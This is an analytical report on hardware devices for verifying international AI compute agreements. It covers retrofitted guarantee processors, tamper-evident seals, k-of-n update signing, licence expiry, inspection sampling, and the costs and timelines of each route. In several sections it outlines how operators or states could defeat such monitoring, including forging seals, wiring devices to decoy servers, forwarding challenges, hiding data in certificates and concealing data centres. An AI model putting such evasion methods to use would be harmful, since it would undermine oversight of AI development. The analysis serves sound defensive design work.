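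The best-known insider case in gambling is that of Ronald Harris, a technician who tested gaming machine software for the Nevada Gaming Control Board in the 1990s. He used his access to alter the software of some slot machines so that accomplices could win. Investigators caught him in 1995, after an accomplice won a suspicious keno jackpot in Atlantic City, and he went to prison. The victims were the casinos, which owned the machines. One case doesn't show how often machines are altered, but the people who check guarantee processors would pose a similar risk, since they would have both the knowledge and the opportunity to sabotage them.

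### Seals tested at Los Alamos

In the early study *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals*, Roger Johnston and his colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, tested 79 types of seal that use no electronics or power. Governments were using or considering some of them for nuclear security and arms control. The team learned to defeat all 79 with quick, low-tech methods. *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* (Johnston and Garcia) reported on 94 seals and discussed their use to protect computers and stored data. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) assessed 198 more.

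A team at Los Alamos National Laboratory took four minutes on average to defeat a seal, with times ranging from three seconds to two hours. In most attacks, the team opened the seal, closed it again and repaired any damage. The researchers said their tools and methods were readily available to almost anyone.

Expensive seals were hardly better than cheap ones. *Cargo Security Issues* (2006) reports 393 attacks on 244 seals whose prices varied by a factor of 10,000. Each extra dollar in price added an average of 0.27 seconds to the time needed to defeat a seal, so a seal that cost $1,000 more would take only about four and a half minutes longer to defeat. The correlation between price and defeat time was only 0.10, so this average is a poor guide to any particular seal. Electronic seals were not necessarily better than simple mechanical ones.

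About 19% of the 244 seals, roughly 46, played a role in nuclear safeguards, the inspections that check whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons. So although Petrie and Aarne suggest borrowing seals from nuclear monitoring, a seal's use by nuclear inspectors doesn't prove that it is secure.

These results come from skilled attackers in a laboratory, and they do not show how often anyone forges a seal in use. The four minutes covers only the time spent at the seal, and finding and practising the method may take far longer. The attackers also did not have to avoid cameras or guards. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which runs nuclear safeguards, combines seals with cameras, material accounts and inspections, and it examines many of its used metal seals at its headquarters.

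The study of 79 seals concluded that minor, inexpensive changes could greatly improve many of them. The Los Alamos team still saw a use for seals, noting in an article for the utility industry that they help to reduce lost revenue and are meant to record entry, not prevent it.

The tests make it more plausible that an operator of sealed AI servers could learn to forge a seal reliably enough that random inspections would miss the forgeries. A verifier should therefore combine the seal with another way of detecting entry that the same attack would not defeat.

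### Where attackers struck

Most of these frauds did not depend on breaking through a sealed case unnoticed:

| Case | Who gained | What the cheat defeated | Who supplied the means |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU tachographs | Drivers and transport companies | The sensor's signal, the driver's identity or the seal | Commercial sellers and some workshops |
| US diesel pickups | Owners | The pollution controls themselves | Commercial sellers |
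| Volkswagen and Cummins | Manufacturers | The official test | Their own engineers |
| Puerto Rico smart meters | Customers | The meter's settings | Current and former employees |
| Nevada slot machines | A technician and his accomplices | The software | The technician |

Of these devices, the tachograph is the closest to a retrofit on an AI chip, because it is a separate recorder attached to a machine that works equally well without it. A truck runs normally when its tachograph receives a false signal. Similarly, an accelerator monitored by a PCIe card, a management module or a power sensor doesn't use the measurements, so an operator can falsify them without disrupting the accelerator's work. Only an interlock on the network path avoids this weakness, because falsifying the data that passes through it would corrupt the operator's own work.

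The EU's remedy of comparing the sensor with an independent source resembles Petrie and Aarne's advice to combine several measurements. The comparison helps only if the sources are independent. For example, an operator who could falsify signals on the shared wiring to a management module could change several of its readings at once.

People sold ways to defeat these devices where there were many potential customers. About 600,000 road haulage companies and 330,000 passenger carriers came under the tachograph rules, and the EPA's estimate implies some 3.7 million diesel pickups with emission controls. Selling one method to thousands of buyers spreads the cost of developing it, and the buyers need no technical skill. Public sales also let the authorities learn about new methods and trace the buyers.

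Inspection clearly mattered, but its effect cannot be measured from these figures. The estimated 15% for US pickups is much higher than the 1–3 offences per 100 vehicles found in European roadside checks. However, the US figure is a total over a decade, based on known sales, while the European figure counts only offences that officers found during brief stops. The devices, motives and penalties also differed, so the gap does not prove that roadside checks prevented most tampering. Comparisons within one scheme are better evidence. Dutch inspectors' surprise repeat calibrations caught more dishonest workshops than ordinary audits did, and researchers found Volkswagen's software by measuring cars under conditions that the official test did not cover.

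### How far the comparison holds for accelerators

Accelerators are easier to inspect than trucks in that large numbers of them stay in one place. If an inspector could examine 20 trays a day, five inspectors could check all 25,000 trays of a 100,000-GPU cluster once a year, whereas European truck drivers meet a roadside check about every three years. Because each tray is worth so much, a verifier can afford better seals, cameras and laboratory tests than a transport authority can for a truck, but an attacker can also spend far more on defeating each enclosure.

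Guarded buildings have a similar drawback. They make it harder for thieves and other outsiders to reach the devices, but the guards usually work for the operator. Police can stop a truck on a public road without warning, but an inspector has to ask for entry to a data centre, and an operator could use a one-night delay to repair the signs of tampering, as the French drivers did. The agreement would have to set a short deadline for access and treat a refusal as a violation, and cameras would have to keep recording while the inspectors waited.

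Governments that agree to carry out inspections may not do so. EU law requires member states to check at least 3% of the days that drivers work, yet six countries fell short in 2021–22. Ireland checked 0.7% and Malta 0.5%. These countries had no known strategic reason to hide their drivers' hours. If a treaty left each state to inspect its own data centres, inspections would suffer the same neglect, and states would have a much stronger motive to ignore violations.

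Penalties also work differently for states. Cummins and Volkswagen were subject to a state that could fine them, jail their employees and order repairs. No court has that power over a major state, so the consequences of being caught would depend on how other states reacted. They might resume their own restricted work or impose sanctions. If they were unwilling to do either, even a reliable seal would not deter tampering.

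The tampering rates do not carry over to accelerators. Truck owners decide separately whether to tamper, so a few per cent may do so in any year, and each adds a small amount of harm. A state would decide once for all the accelerators it controlled, and would probably tamper with none or with thousands. A rate that transport regulators tolerate could also be far too high for a compute cap. In a country with a million accelerators, 3% would be 30,000, nearly twice as many GPUs as Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

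A state would not need a commercial trade in tampering methods either, because its own laboratories could develop a method and its staff could use it on every enclosure without advertising it. It would also control the local technicians, as some transport companies controlled the workshops that calibrated their tachographs, which is another reason for inspectors to supervise repairs. The verifier would also have to protect the supply chain, because someone could divert some chips before they received a guarantee processor, as Petrie and Aarne warn.

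Large-scale tampering is harder to keep secret, which favours the verifier. A truck driver can buy a defeat device and tell nobody, but tampering with thousands of trays would involve many technicians, and a single witness or failed repair could expose it. Still, Volkswagen hid its software from regulators for years even though dozens of employees took part, so a large conspiracy can last long enough to matter.

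The record is less useful for judging devices meant to enforce rules against an open violator. Tachographs and emission controls do not erase keys or disable the engine when someone tampers with them, and the drivers and companies that defeated them tried not to be caught. No government in these cases openly ordered devices removed from machines it controlled, which is the attack a tamper-responsive enclosure would have to withstand.

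## Building, inspecting and updating devices that rivals can trust

A state that lets outsiders attach a device to its AI accelerators has reason to fear that the device will copy its models, or that the device's designers could use it to switch the accelerators off. The verifier worries that the state will disable the device or feed it false data. Measures that reassure one side can alarm the other. For example, a sealed case that stops the state from rewiring the device also stops it from checking for a hidden transmitter.

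### Beijing's questions to Nvidia

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20, an AI chip the company sold in China. The regulator asked for an explanation and supporting documents, according to China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). It claimed, in a statement quoted by TRT World (2025), that US AI experts had revealed mature technology in Nvidia's chips for tracking them and shutting them down remotely. It also noted that US lawmakers wanted tracking in exported chips. Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would give "anyone a remote way to access or control them" (Fortune, 2025).

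Nvidia expanded on this in August in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, arguing that any control built into the hardware creates a single point of failure that attackers could exploit. Its main example is the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) introduced in 1993 to provide strong encryption while still letting the government read the messages. Researchers found flaws that allowed tampering, and the government's access undermined users' confidence. Nvidia accepts monitoring software that customers install knowingly, as well as a phone's remote-wipe feature, because the user controls them.

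That distinction has since become less clear. Since November 2026 Nvidia has required foreign neoclouds to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which had been optional. Earlier that month US congressman Bill Foster said Nvidia had told him privately that it could locate its chips, according to Vlachakis (2026), writing for the Greek site Techblog. Neither development shows that Nvidia can disable a chip. Sharma (2026) notes in *'Kill switch'*, a column in an Indian newspaper, that there is no widely documented case of Nvidia, AMD or Intel admitting to remotely disabling chips over an export violation. But a state that cannot examine a closed design has to rely on the company's word that it cannot disable the chips.

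A verification device could not rely on the same denial, because everyone would know it was built to observe accelerators, and perhaps to block them. Its designers would have to show that it does nothing else.

### What the device can send and what it can stop

Petrie and Aarne require that a flexHEG device contain no hidden means of surveillance or control and no deliberate flaws that would let insiders evade the rules. They also want outsiders to be able to check that it works as expected.

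To limit spying, the guarantee processor sends out only its signed certificate. Updates can arrive on any medium, so the device needs no internet connection, and the operator can examine everything the device sends. A hostile designer might still hide data in the certificate, for example in the random numbers that some signature methods use. The parties would need to agree on a certificate format and signature method that left no room for hidden data.

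The risk of a kill switch depends on where the device is attached. An interlock in the NIC can stop a job, but a power probe or a card that only reads memory cannot. If an agreement needs only verification, its members could choose devices that cannot block anything.

If the agreement needs enforcement, the device's purpose is to be able to stop an accelerator. Publishing the design would address Nvidia's objection to secret controls, and requiring several parties' signatures would address its objection to a single point of control. But the owner still could not overrule the device, which Nvidia also objects to.

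### Comparing chips with a published design

Aarne and Petrie (2025) argue in *Part III* of the flexHEG reports that commercial security chips are a poor starting point, because their makers often tie them closely to other proprietary parts, design them for less determined attackers and rush them to market. Aarne and Petrie prefer open designs from non-profit projects.

A design's weaknesses may go unnoticed even after it is published. People have long speculated that the NSA planted subtle weaknesses in two US cryptographic standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that rival states review the design together and require a justification for every choice. A very suspicious state might accept only a new design that it had helped to create. Aarne and Petrie expect the processor's logic and firmware to be easier to check after the fact than the enclosure, because physical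 security is a less established science than cryptography.

The finished chips also have to match the design. Petrie and Aarne suggest scanning randomly selected chips and comparing the images with the published layout. The manufacturer must not know which chips the inspectors will choose. A scan can reveal added circuits but may miss sabotage that changes only the chemical treatment of the silicon.

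Ordinary testing could miss a hidden function triggered by one particular 64-bit number, because trying every possible number at a billion a second would take about 585 years.

FPGAs could make factory sabotage harder, because engineers configure them after manufacture and a saboteur at the factory would not know which part of the chip will later hold a key or check a signature. The parties can publish the configuration and load any of several versions that do the same job with different layouts. An FPGA's regular structure may also make irregularities easier to see in a scan. However, FPGAs are usually slower than dedicated chips, a disadvantage for an interlock that must keep up with the network.

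### Processors from rival manufacturers

A device could also run the same instructions on guarantee processors from several manufacturers and compare their answers. With three processors, it can follow the majority, so one sabotaged chip cannot approve a false result.

This works less well with only two rival blocs, because whichever bloc supplied two of the three chips would control the vote. Aarne and Petrie describe an alternative in which each bloc supplies one processor and the device locks down unless both give the same answer. Neither bloc could then approve a false result alone, but either could stop the accelerators by making its processor disagree. Petrie and Aarne also warn that using several processors may make this kind of sabotage more likely.

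| Arrangement | Who could get a false result accepted | Who could stop an honest operator |
|---|---|---|
| One processor | Its maker | Its maker |
| Two processors that must agree | Both makers together | Either maker |
| Three processors, majority decides | Any two makers together | Any two makers together |

An attacker who altered the part that compares the processors' answers would not need to alter the processors themselves. Aarne and Petrie suggest protecting this part with several nested enclosures, each made by a different bloc. Redundant parts cost more, but Aarne and Petrie hope that raising the overhead from 5% to 10% of the accelerator's cost would be tolerable.

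The blocs could instead make enclosures for each other's accelerators. Each would want to build an enclosure that the other could not open. A bloc would gain little by hiding a weakness in an enclosure if the agreement kept that bloc away from the chips inside. Aarne and Petrie do not recommend that the blocs make guarantee processors for each other, because a bloc could hide a flaw in one that restricted its rival's accelerators.

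### Approval by k of n parties

Most consumer devices accept an update if the manufacturer has signed it. A guarantee processor could instead hold the public keys of n parties and accept an update only if at least k of them have signed it. Petrie and Aarne's procedure works as follows:

1. The processor computes a hash of the update.
2. It ignores any signature from a party that is not on its list, and any second signature from the same party.
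3. It checks each remaining signature against the hash and the signer's public key.
4. It installs the update once it has counted k valid signatures.

If four of five parties must approve an update, it takes two refusals to block one. Four parties could therefore pass a rule that slowed a type of chip used mainly by the fifth. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to demand a veto for this reason. If every major state has a veto, a new safety rule cannot take effect until the state least worried about the risk agrees to it.

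The signature threshold can vary with the type of change. A new version of the whole system might need a large majority, while adjusting one number within an agreed range might need fewer signatures. Updates can also change the list of parties and the threshold itself. Those changes should be the hardest to pass, because otherwise a temporary majority could remove everyone else from the list.

A signature proves that a party approved an update, but it is hard to prove that a party has not secretly signed another. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each party's signing key inside a guarantee processor that gives every signature a serial number or timestamp and refuses to sign conflicting versions. They leave the details to later research.

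### Rules that expire

If the devices only verify, updates can be voluntary, because a verifier can reject a certificate based on old rules. If the devices also enforce the rules, voluntary updates would let an operator avoid a new rule by not installing it.

To prevent this, the device could require a licence that expires, as in the offline licensing proposed for existing firmware. Each licence could set the oldest version of the rules the device may run. If the licence has expired or the rules are too old, the device would stop the accelerator. With three-month licences, an operator could ignore a new rule for up to three months. Aarne and Petrie suggest expiry after about a month at first, so that states can correct early bugs quickly, and longer periods once the firmware is stable.

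Short licence periods shift the burden to operators. A cluster with 25,000 trays and one device per tray would need 100,000 renewals a year with three-month licences, and 1.3 million with weekly ones. Software could load most of them, but a late delivery could stop the whole cluster. If the cluster's accelerators cost $4 billion and last five years, each idle day wastes about $2.2 million of their value.

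Some operators keep their most sensitive systems off outside networks and would have to carry licences in by hand. Petrie and Aarne suggest a data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction, so licences could enter automatically and no data could leave by the same route.

The licence can measure time with a clock or by counting processor cycles. A cycle counter is simpler, but an operator could leave an accelerator idle to save its allowance and use it after the rules changed. Usage reports would reduce this risk but reveal more about the operator's work to outsiders.

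Expiry also gives states a way to threaten each other. If negotiations over the next version failed, every device would stop. A state that had secretly learned to bypass its own devices could disable its rivals' accelerators by refusing to sign.

Aarne and Petrie therefore let a smaller group extend the current rules. If one signature were enough, a state could publicly approve stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. Requiring two signatures out of three would stop a single state from doing this, but any two states could then refuse to sign until the third gave in.

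Devices could also fall back on a set of basic rules that allowed small computations and that nobody could revoke. This would protect ordinary users, but Aarne and Petrie think it is too difficult for early versions. No update could fix a security flaw in the basic rules without the users' cooperation.

### From the factory to the right accelerator

More people handle a retrofit than a guarantee processor built into the accelerator's die. The retrofit is made in its own factory, tested and shipped separately, and then someone has to attach it to an accelerator that another company made.

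Aarne and Petrie propose locking factory equipment to the approved design and keeping inspectors from each major bloc on site. Finished chips would go to randomly chosen laboratories independent of the manufacturer, then travel in tamper-evident packaging. Each customer would receive a random selection of chips, so a saboteur could not send a weakened batch to a particular buyer.

They would also test about one finished device in 1,000 in detail, attacking it to see whether its tamper response works, and scan some of the sample. If a saboteur had altered 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%, chance of including at least one. If the tests recognised an altered device only half the time, the chance of discovering one would be about 39%. Testing three devices in 1,000 would raise the chance of sampling an altered device to 95%, but would mean testing 3,000 devices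 per million made.

Installation is the riskiest step for accelerators already in use. Their owner has had them for years and might have hidden an extra connection before the inspectors came. A supervised installation could work like this:

1. Inspectors examine the open tray for unexpected parts or wiring.
2. They fit the device, which sends each accelerator a random number to sign with its own hardware key.
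3. They record which device belongs to which accelerators, then seal the tray.
4. The device repeats the challenge at random times while it is in service.

If each crew took an hour per tray, 20 crews working eight hours a day would need 156 days to fit 25,000 trays. The challenge also relies on keys that the accelerator's maker controls, and older chips may need to be identified another way, such as by a fingerprint of their manufacturing flaws.

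An operator might later detach the device and connect it to a decoy server. The device would keep issuing accurate certificates for the decoy while the original accelerators ran unmonitored. The secure enclosure is meant to prevent this. Repeated challenges would help, but an operator could forward them to the original accelerators over a network, so the device would have to reject answers that came too slowly.

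Most ways of detaching a device would involve switching something off. Aarne and Petrie suggest that devices log every period without power and that operators explain each one to inspectors. The log is useful only if the device's clock keeps running while the power is off, which requires a battery.

Repairs also break the pairing between a GPU and its guarantee device. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs in which operators physically replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would need about 450 replacements a year, and inspectors would have to pair each new GPU with a guarantee device. Aarne and Petrie would send failed flexHEG devices to a trusted facility for destruction, so that nobody could recover the devices' keys.

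### How many servers to inspect

Random inspections can detect both broken seals and detached devices. If a fraction f of the servers are altered and inspectors check n at random, the chance of finding at least one is the same as for a co-processor's random checks:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of servers are altered and inspectors recognise every alteration they see, checking 300 servers at random gives a probability of 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, of finding at least one. If inspectors recognise only half the alterations, each check has a 0.5% chance of success, and the probability falls to 1 − 0.995^300, or about 78%. Reaching 95% again takes about 600 checks, which one inspector checking 20 servers a day could complete in 30 working days.

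What matters is the share of altered servers, so the same number of them is harder to find in a larger stock. A state that wanted as many GPUs as Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B would have to alter 4,096 trays of four:

| Altered trays | Checks for a 95% chance if inspectors recognise every alteration | If they recognise half |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 of 25,000 (16%) | 17 | 36 |
| 4,096 of 250,000 (1.6%) | 182 | 365 |
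| 1% of any large stock | 299 | 598 |

As with forged seals, the 78% figure holds only if inspectors' mistakes are independent. If there is a 50% chance that the operator's method of hiding alterations fools them every time, checking 300 servers would have only about a 48% chance of success, and checking more could not raise that above 50%. Changing the inspection method would help more than checking more servers.

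Sampling is even less likely to catch a thief who opens a single tray, because checking 300 of 25,000 trays would include that tray only 1.2% of the time.

The operator must not know in advance which servers will be inspected. Inspectors can draw the list at random when they arrive. If both sides contribute to the random numbers, the operator can also be sure that the inspectors are not picking the servers they most want to see.

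Random return requests, which Avellar and Grunewald propose for export controls, could replace some visits. Owners would send selected chips to a nearby US embassy or similar office within 24 to 48 hours, and the US government would keep spare chips to replace them temporarily. Owners of sealed trays would have to return the whole tray, because removing one chip would break the seal. The destination would also need to be neutral, because a state that fears foreign spies is unlikely to send its accelerators, with whatever data remains in their storage, to a rival's embassy.

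## Retrofits compared with redesigning the accelerator

Building the guarantee processor into the accelerator's die would avoid much of the work of pairing and inspecting separate devices. Nobody could detach the processor or connect it to a decoy server. But only chips made after the change would have it. The table compares this route with a retrofit that puts a replacement NIC or plug-in card in a sealed server.

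| | Retrofit | New die |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment speed | 2–4 years if integration is easy, because technicians can fit the device to chips already in service | 3.7–7.9 years, because designers must change each chip and old chips must then lose importance |
| Tamper resistance | Weaker, because an attacker who opens the enclosure can reach the connection between device and accelerator | Stronger, because the signals stay inside the chip and altering them takes laboratory tools |
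| Data access | Partial, because a NIC misses NVLink traffic and an operator can falsify memory reads | Fullest, because the processor can read instructions and memory directly |
| Server compatibility | Uneven, because the device has to fit each server's slots, cooling and network | Good, because server makers design around the finished chip |
| Cost | Perhaps 1–5% of the accelerator's price, plus installation, because every server needs a device | Little extra silicon, but high design costs, and very high costs if owners must replace old chips early |
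| Who must cooperate | Data-centre owners and network-card makers, plus the chip designer for protected memory and NVLink | Every major accelerator designer, because each has its own die |

A designer could also reprogram the small control processors inside its chips. Petrie and Aarne write that each Nvidia GPU reportedly has 10 to 40 of them. Some run Nvidia's GPU System Processor, which can reach everything in the GPU, including the memory controllers. Reprogramming them would give a verifier much of the data access that a new die would, without new silicon. But only the designer can sign the firmware, and auditors would find it hard to check how that firmware behaves on a closed chip.

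### Years until each route covers most accelerators

Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that changing all the leading designs would take one to four years from when a designer begins work. Nvidia does not publish its schedules, but some sources say a major change takes three years from design to release. Older chips would then remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years.

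The figures for older chips come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, which found that the total computing power of Nvidia's installed chips was doubling every 10 months. At that rate, the chips in service when a new generation launches would hold about 11% of the total after 2.7 years and 4% after 3.9. If the total doubled every 20 months instead, their share would take 5.4 to 7.8 years to fall that far, and the whole redesign would take 6.4 to 11.8 years. Petrie and Aarne doubt that the faster growth can continue after 2030, because AI would start to use a significant fraction of the world's electricity.

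Epoch has since counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, a figure that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. A redesign would not cover these existing chips. The total gives no growth rate, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the 10-month doubling.

The estimate also assumes that old chips stop mattering once newer ones far outnumber them, which is reasonable for a race to build the largest model but not for an agreement with a fixed cap. At peak speed, 10,000 H100s need about 58 days to perform 10^26 operations, however many newer chips exist. Under a fixed cap, the switch to redesigned chips would be complete only when the old chips had worn out or their owners had given them up.

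Petrie and Aarne estimate that retrofits could be deployed in two to four years, but only if the parts are easy to integrate. Otherwise, deployment would have to wait for designers to include the hardware themselves. A redesigned chip could start shipping in one to four years, so the two routes might produce their first devices at about the same time. Retrofits have the advantage of not having to wait for old chips to lose importance.

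| Route | Estimate | If work had begun in April 2025 | If work begins in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic tamper-evident enclosure | 1–3 years | 2026–2028 | 2028–2030 |
| Retrofit with easy integration | 2–4 years | 2027–2029 | 2029–2031 |
| Redesigned chips displace old ones | 3.7–7.9 years | Late 2028 to early 2033 | Late 2030 to late 2034 |

Petrie and Aarne chose 2027 as the original target for deployment at scale because companies planned huge data centres for 2025 to 2030, and AI development after 2030 might still run on the same hardware. Even a full programme that started the month they published would have met the target only at the fast end of their range. A programme starting now would probably deliver its first full retrofits after companies had built most of those data centres, leaving many more servers to convert.

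Ansari cites a separate estimate, by Onni Aarne and others, that on-chip mechanisms would take leading chip firms 18 months to 4 years to develop, and that wide deployment would take another 4 years. The total of 5.5 to 8 years overlaps the upper half of the flexHEG range. But Aarne also co-wrote the flexHEG estimate, so the agreement is weak confirmation.

### Development and hardware costs

Petrie and Aarne suggest $10 million to $100 million for a third-party programme that would produce a working retrofit for leading accelerators. They split the work into four projects:

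| Project | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2–10 |
| Guarantee processor, including a study of existing NICs | 12–44 |
| Logging and checking the compute graph | About 24 |
| Automatic checks of rules against the graph | At least 14 |
| Total | 52–92 or more |

At an assumed $300,000 per person-year, the labour would cost $16 million to $28 million. The upper part of the budget could also cover manufacturing test chips, buying accelerators, hiring attackers and developing an alternative design in parallel. The total excludes the work of combining the four projects, which Petrie and Aarne consider the main uncertainty.

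Equipping the 20.2 million installed chips would cost far more than developing the device. If each chip cost $30,000, the price Baker and colleagues use for an H100, a device that added 1–2% to that price would cost $6 billion to $12 billion across all the chips, and one that added 5% would cost about $30 billion.

A new die needs little extra silicon. Ansari describes Petrie's proposal to spread 10,000 security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use at most 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. These blocks only meter and license the chip's use, so a processor that also rechecked the arithmetic would need more. The larger cost would come from replacing old chips early. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion, and at the same price per chip, replacing all 20.2 million chips would cost about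 $600 billion.

### How ready each route is

Versions of the security features needed for built-in verification are already common, but Baker and colleagues doubt that those in the current or next generation of AI chips are robust. They assess readiness only qualitatively and give no dates. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. Leading AI chips also lack a separate region used only for security, which the experts Baker and colleagues interviewed often recommended. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a flaw in the silicon once the chip is made.

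According to the same paper, attached devices are easier to secure, because their makers can put security ahead of speed and choose suppliers that the verifier trusts. However, these devices have to infer from outside what a chip is doing, and several of the algorithms for this are incomplete. The most powerful network taps would also require changes to the proprietary hardware beside the chip, so a retrofit that monitored everything would need some redesign.

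Baker and colleagues conclude that operators could probably evade both kinds of verification until research makes substantial progress. They think states could set up whistleblower programmes and staff interviews with much less preparation, though it is unclear how reliable these would be.

Ansari rates mechanisms on a scale adapted from technology readiness levels, which run from 1 for a concept to 9 for a proven system. On-chip metering is at level 2 or 3, meaning it is plausible but has no working prototype. IFP proposes a three-year programme to reach level 5 or 6, a prototype demonstrated in realistic conditions. On Ansari's scale, this would still be "near-term" and need further engineering, because deployable systems start at level 7.

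### Projects, funders and tests by late 2026

The known grants have been small. Baker and colleagues report that the philanthropic Survival and Flourishing Fund granted $4.1 million for flexHEG research in 2024. Longview Philanthropy announced $2 million to $10 million in 2025 for hardware-enabled mechanisms, including some that are not for verification. Together these grants total $6.1 million to $14.1 million, around the bottom of the range that Petrie and Aarne suggested. IFP argues that industry won't build the technology in time by itself, because no company has the right combination of skills, resources and incentives.

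The software closest to use comes from companies such as Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, which, according to Petrie and Aarne, are working on signed records of how developers trained a model. EQTY's method uses keys in the CPU and GPU to sign a record of the software loaded at the start and the code and data loaded later. An auditor with the full logs can check them against the signatures. In a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute used confidential computing to run safety evaluations without exposing private information. Neither approach prevents an operator from running other software on other machines.

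| Component | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in features | Secure boot and attestation on Nvidia chips, and the optional Fleet Intelligence agent | Protection against an owner with physical access |
| Power probes | Recordings from single H200 cards | Tests on racks and on operators who adapt to the detector |
| Gateway for recording traffic | A design and a Python simulation | A device running at data-centre speed |
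| Guarantee processor | Open designs for security chips, and a prototype that measures power | A processor that rechecks an accelerator's arithmetic |
| Interlock in the NIC | Commercial cards that encrypt traffic, such as Amazon's Nitro | An open design that checks rules and that rival states accept |
| Tamper-responsive enclosure | Small security cards, and a radio detector tested on one ordinary server | An enclosure tested on a hot AI server |

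The published attacks on confidential computing, seals and workload classifiers each cover only one part of a retrofit. In April 2026 Ansari still classed flexHEG as a design without a working prototype, so outside specialists had no complete system to attack. Baker and colleagues recommend building and piloting the devices, then having leading security teams or intelligence agencies attack them before they are manufactured in quantity.

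### Fitting devices to 20 million chips

If each server holds eight accelerators, the 20.2 million chips would fill about 2.5 million servers. If a technician needs four hours per server to shut it down, fit and pair the device, seal the case and test it, the retrofit would take 10.1 million hours, or about 5,000 person-years at 2,000 hours a year.

| Assumption | Units to fit | Person-years at four hours each |
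|---|---|---|
| All chips, eight per server | 2.5 million | 5,050 |
| All chips, four per tray | 5.05 million | 10,100 |
| Only chips traced to an owner, eight per server | 1.96 million | 3,925 |
| Only chips in facilities that Epoch has identified, eight per server | 379,000 | 760 |
| One power sensor per 72-chip rack | 281,000 | 560 |

These figures double if an inspector accompanies each technician. The chip count is also uncertain, because Koopmanschap and Barten describe the 20.2 million as "chips" but compare it with sites measured in H100-equivalents. If the figure is in H100-equivalents and newer chips count as several each, fewer servers would need retrofitting.

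Wages would be a small part of the cost. At $100,000 each, 5,000 person-years would cost $500 million, compared with $6 billion or more for the devices. Training enough people whom both sides trust and making 2.5 million devices would probably take longer than installing them. Baker and colleagues expect that small margins of error might require millions of devices, with a sensor or tap for every accelerator. One sensor per rack would be much quicker to install but less precise.

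New servers would add to the backlog. If 10 million more chips a year arrived without devices, 2,500 technicians would have to work full time just to keep up. Server makers could fit the devices before delivery, which would also give operators less time alone with unmonitored hardware.

Recorders at the edge of a data centre avoid most of this work, but they miss jobs whose results stay inside the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that, under extreme assumptions, a 100,000-GPU cluster would send out about 40 gigabytes a second. Four 100-gigabit links could carry that, and a larger cluster would need more of the same equipment.

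### Chips the verifier doesn't know about

Inspectors can fit devices only to accelerators whose location they know. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcing an AI agreement into three problems: keeping monitored sites from breaking the rules, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding hidden chips. A retrofit helps with the first and, if server makers install it, with part of the second, but not with the third.

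Epoch traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The other 3.36 million belong partly to smaller known companies and partly to owners Epoch could not identify. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch identified the facilities housing just 15% of the chips, though it searched only for large sites.

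Small data centres are hard to find. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, or about 10 megawatts, usually has cooling towers, which are rare on other buildings of that size. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the coolers resemble those of a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, a program that searches satellite images detected every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. These results assume nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that deliberate concealment could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

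Such a site could break most of the caps that treaty proposals contain. Of the eight proposals they compared, four set a strict limit on training operations: one at 10^24, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. At an H100's peak of 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second, a hidden cluster would reach those limits in:

| Cap | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 14 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 10^25 | 6 days | 14 hours |
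| 10^27 | 19 months | 58 days |

Real runs would take longer, but even at a third of peak speed the smaller cluster would pass 10^25 within three weeks.

A new die would close part of this gap. Baker and colleagues describe tamper-proof chips that refuse to run work that breaks the rules, or that stop working without a fresh licence. If every factory built this into its chips, a hidden data centre filled with new chips would be useless for violations. Chips that are already hidden would still work, and retrofits can't reach them either, so the verifier would have to find them through whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the verifier would need to do this search only at the start of the agreement if the parties tracked all new chips from then on.

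### Waiting for the new die

If a state can wait, a redesigned chip gives it better evidence and leaves an attacker fewer places to interfere. Smugglers also have less chance to divert chips before a guarantee processor is added, because the factory prints it with the rest of the circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes almost all advanced logic chips and that only three firms make high-bandwidth memory. They expect this concentration to last for years, so a change at a few companies could reach nearly every new accelerator. Retrofitting would cost billions of dollars, and the retrofitted chips might provide only 4–11% of total computing power within four years. An attacker might also detach the added devices, and a weak device could give a state false confidence.

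But if researchers found a flaw in a new die that firmware could not fix, the only options would be to accept it or replace the chips, whereas replacing a faulty retrofit would cost a small fraction of the accelerator's price. Designers are also under pressure to release faster chips, and a separate security review delays them. Rival states would each have to trust the other side's designers or scan the chips they produce. Ansari is less confident about the supply chain, and argues that the period in which a few factories could impose such a change is shrinking and may last only about as long as development would take.

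### Retrofitting now

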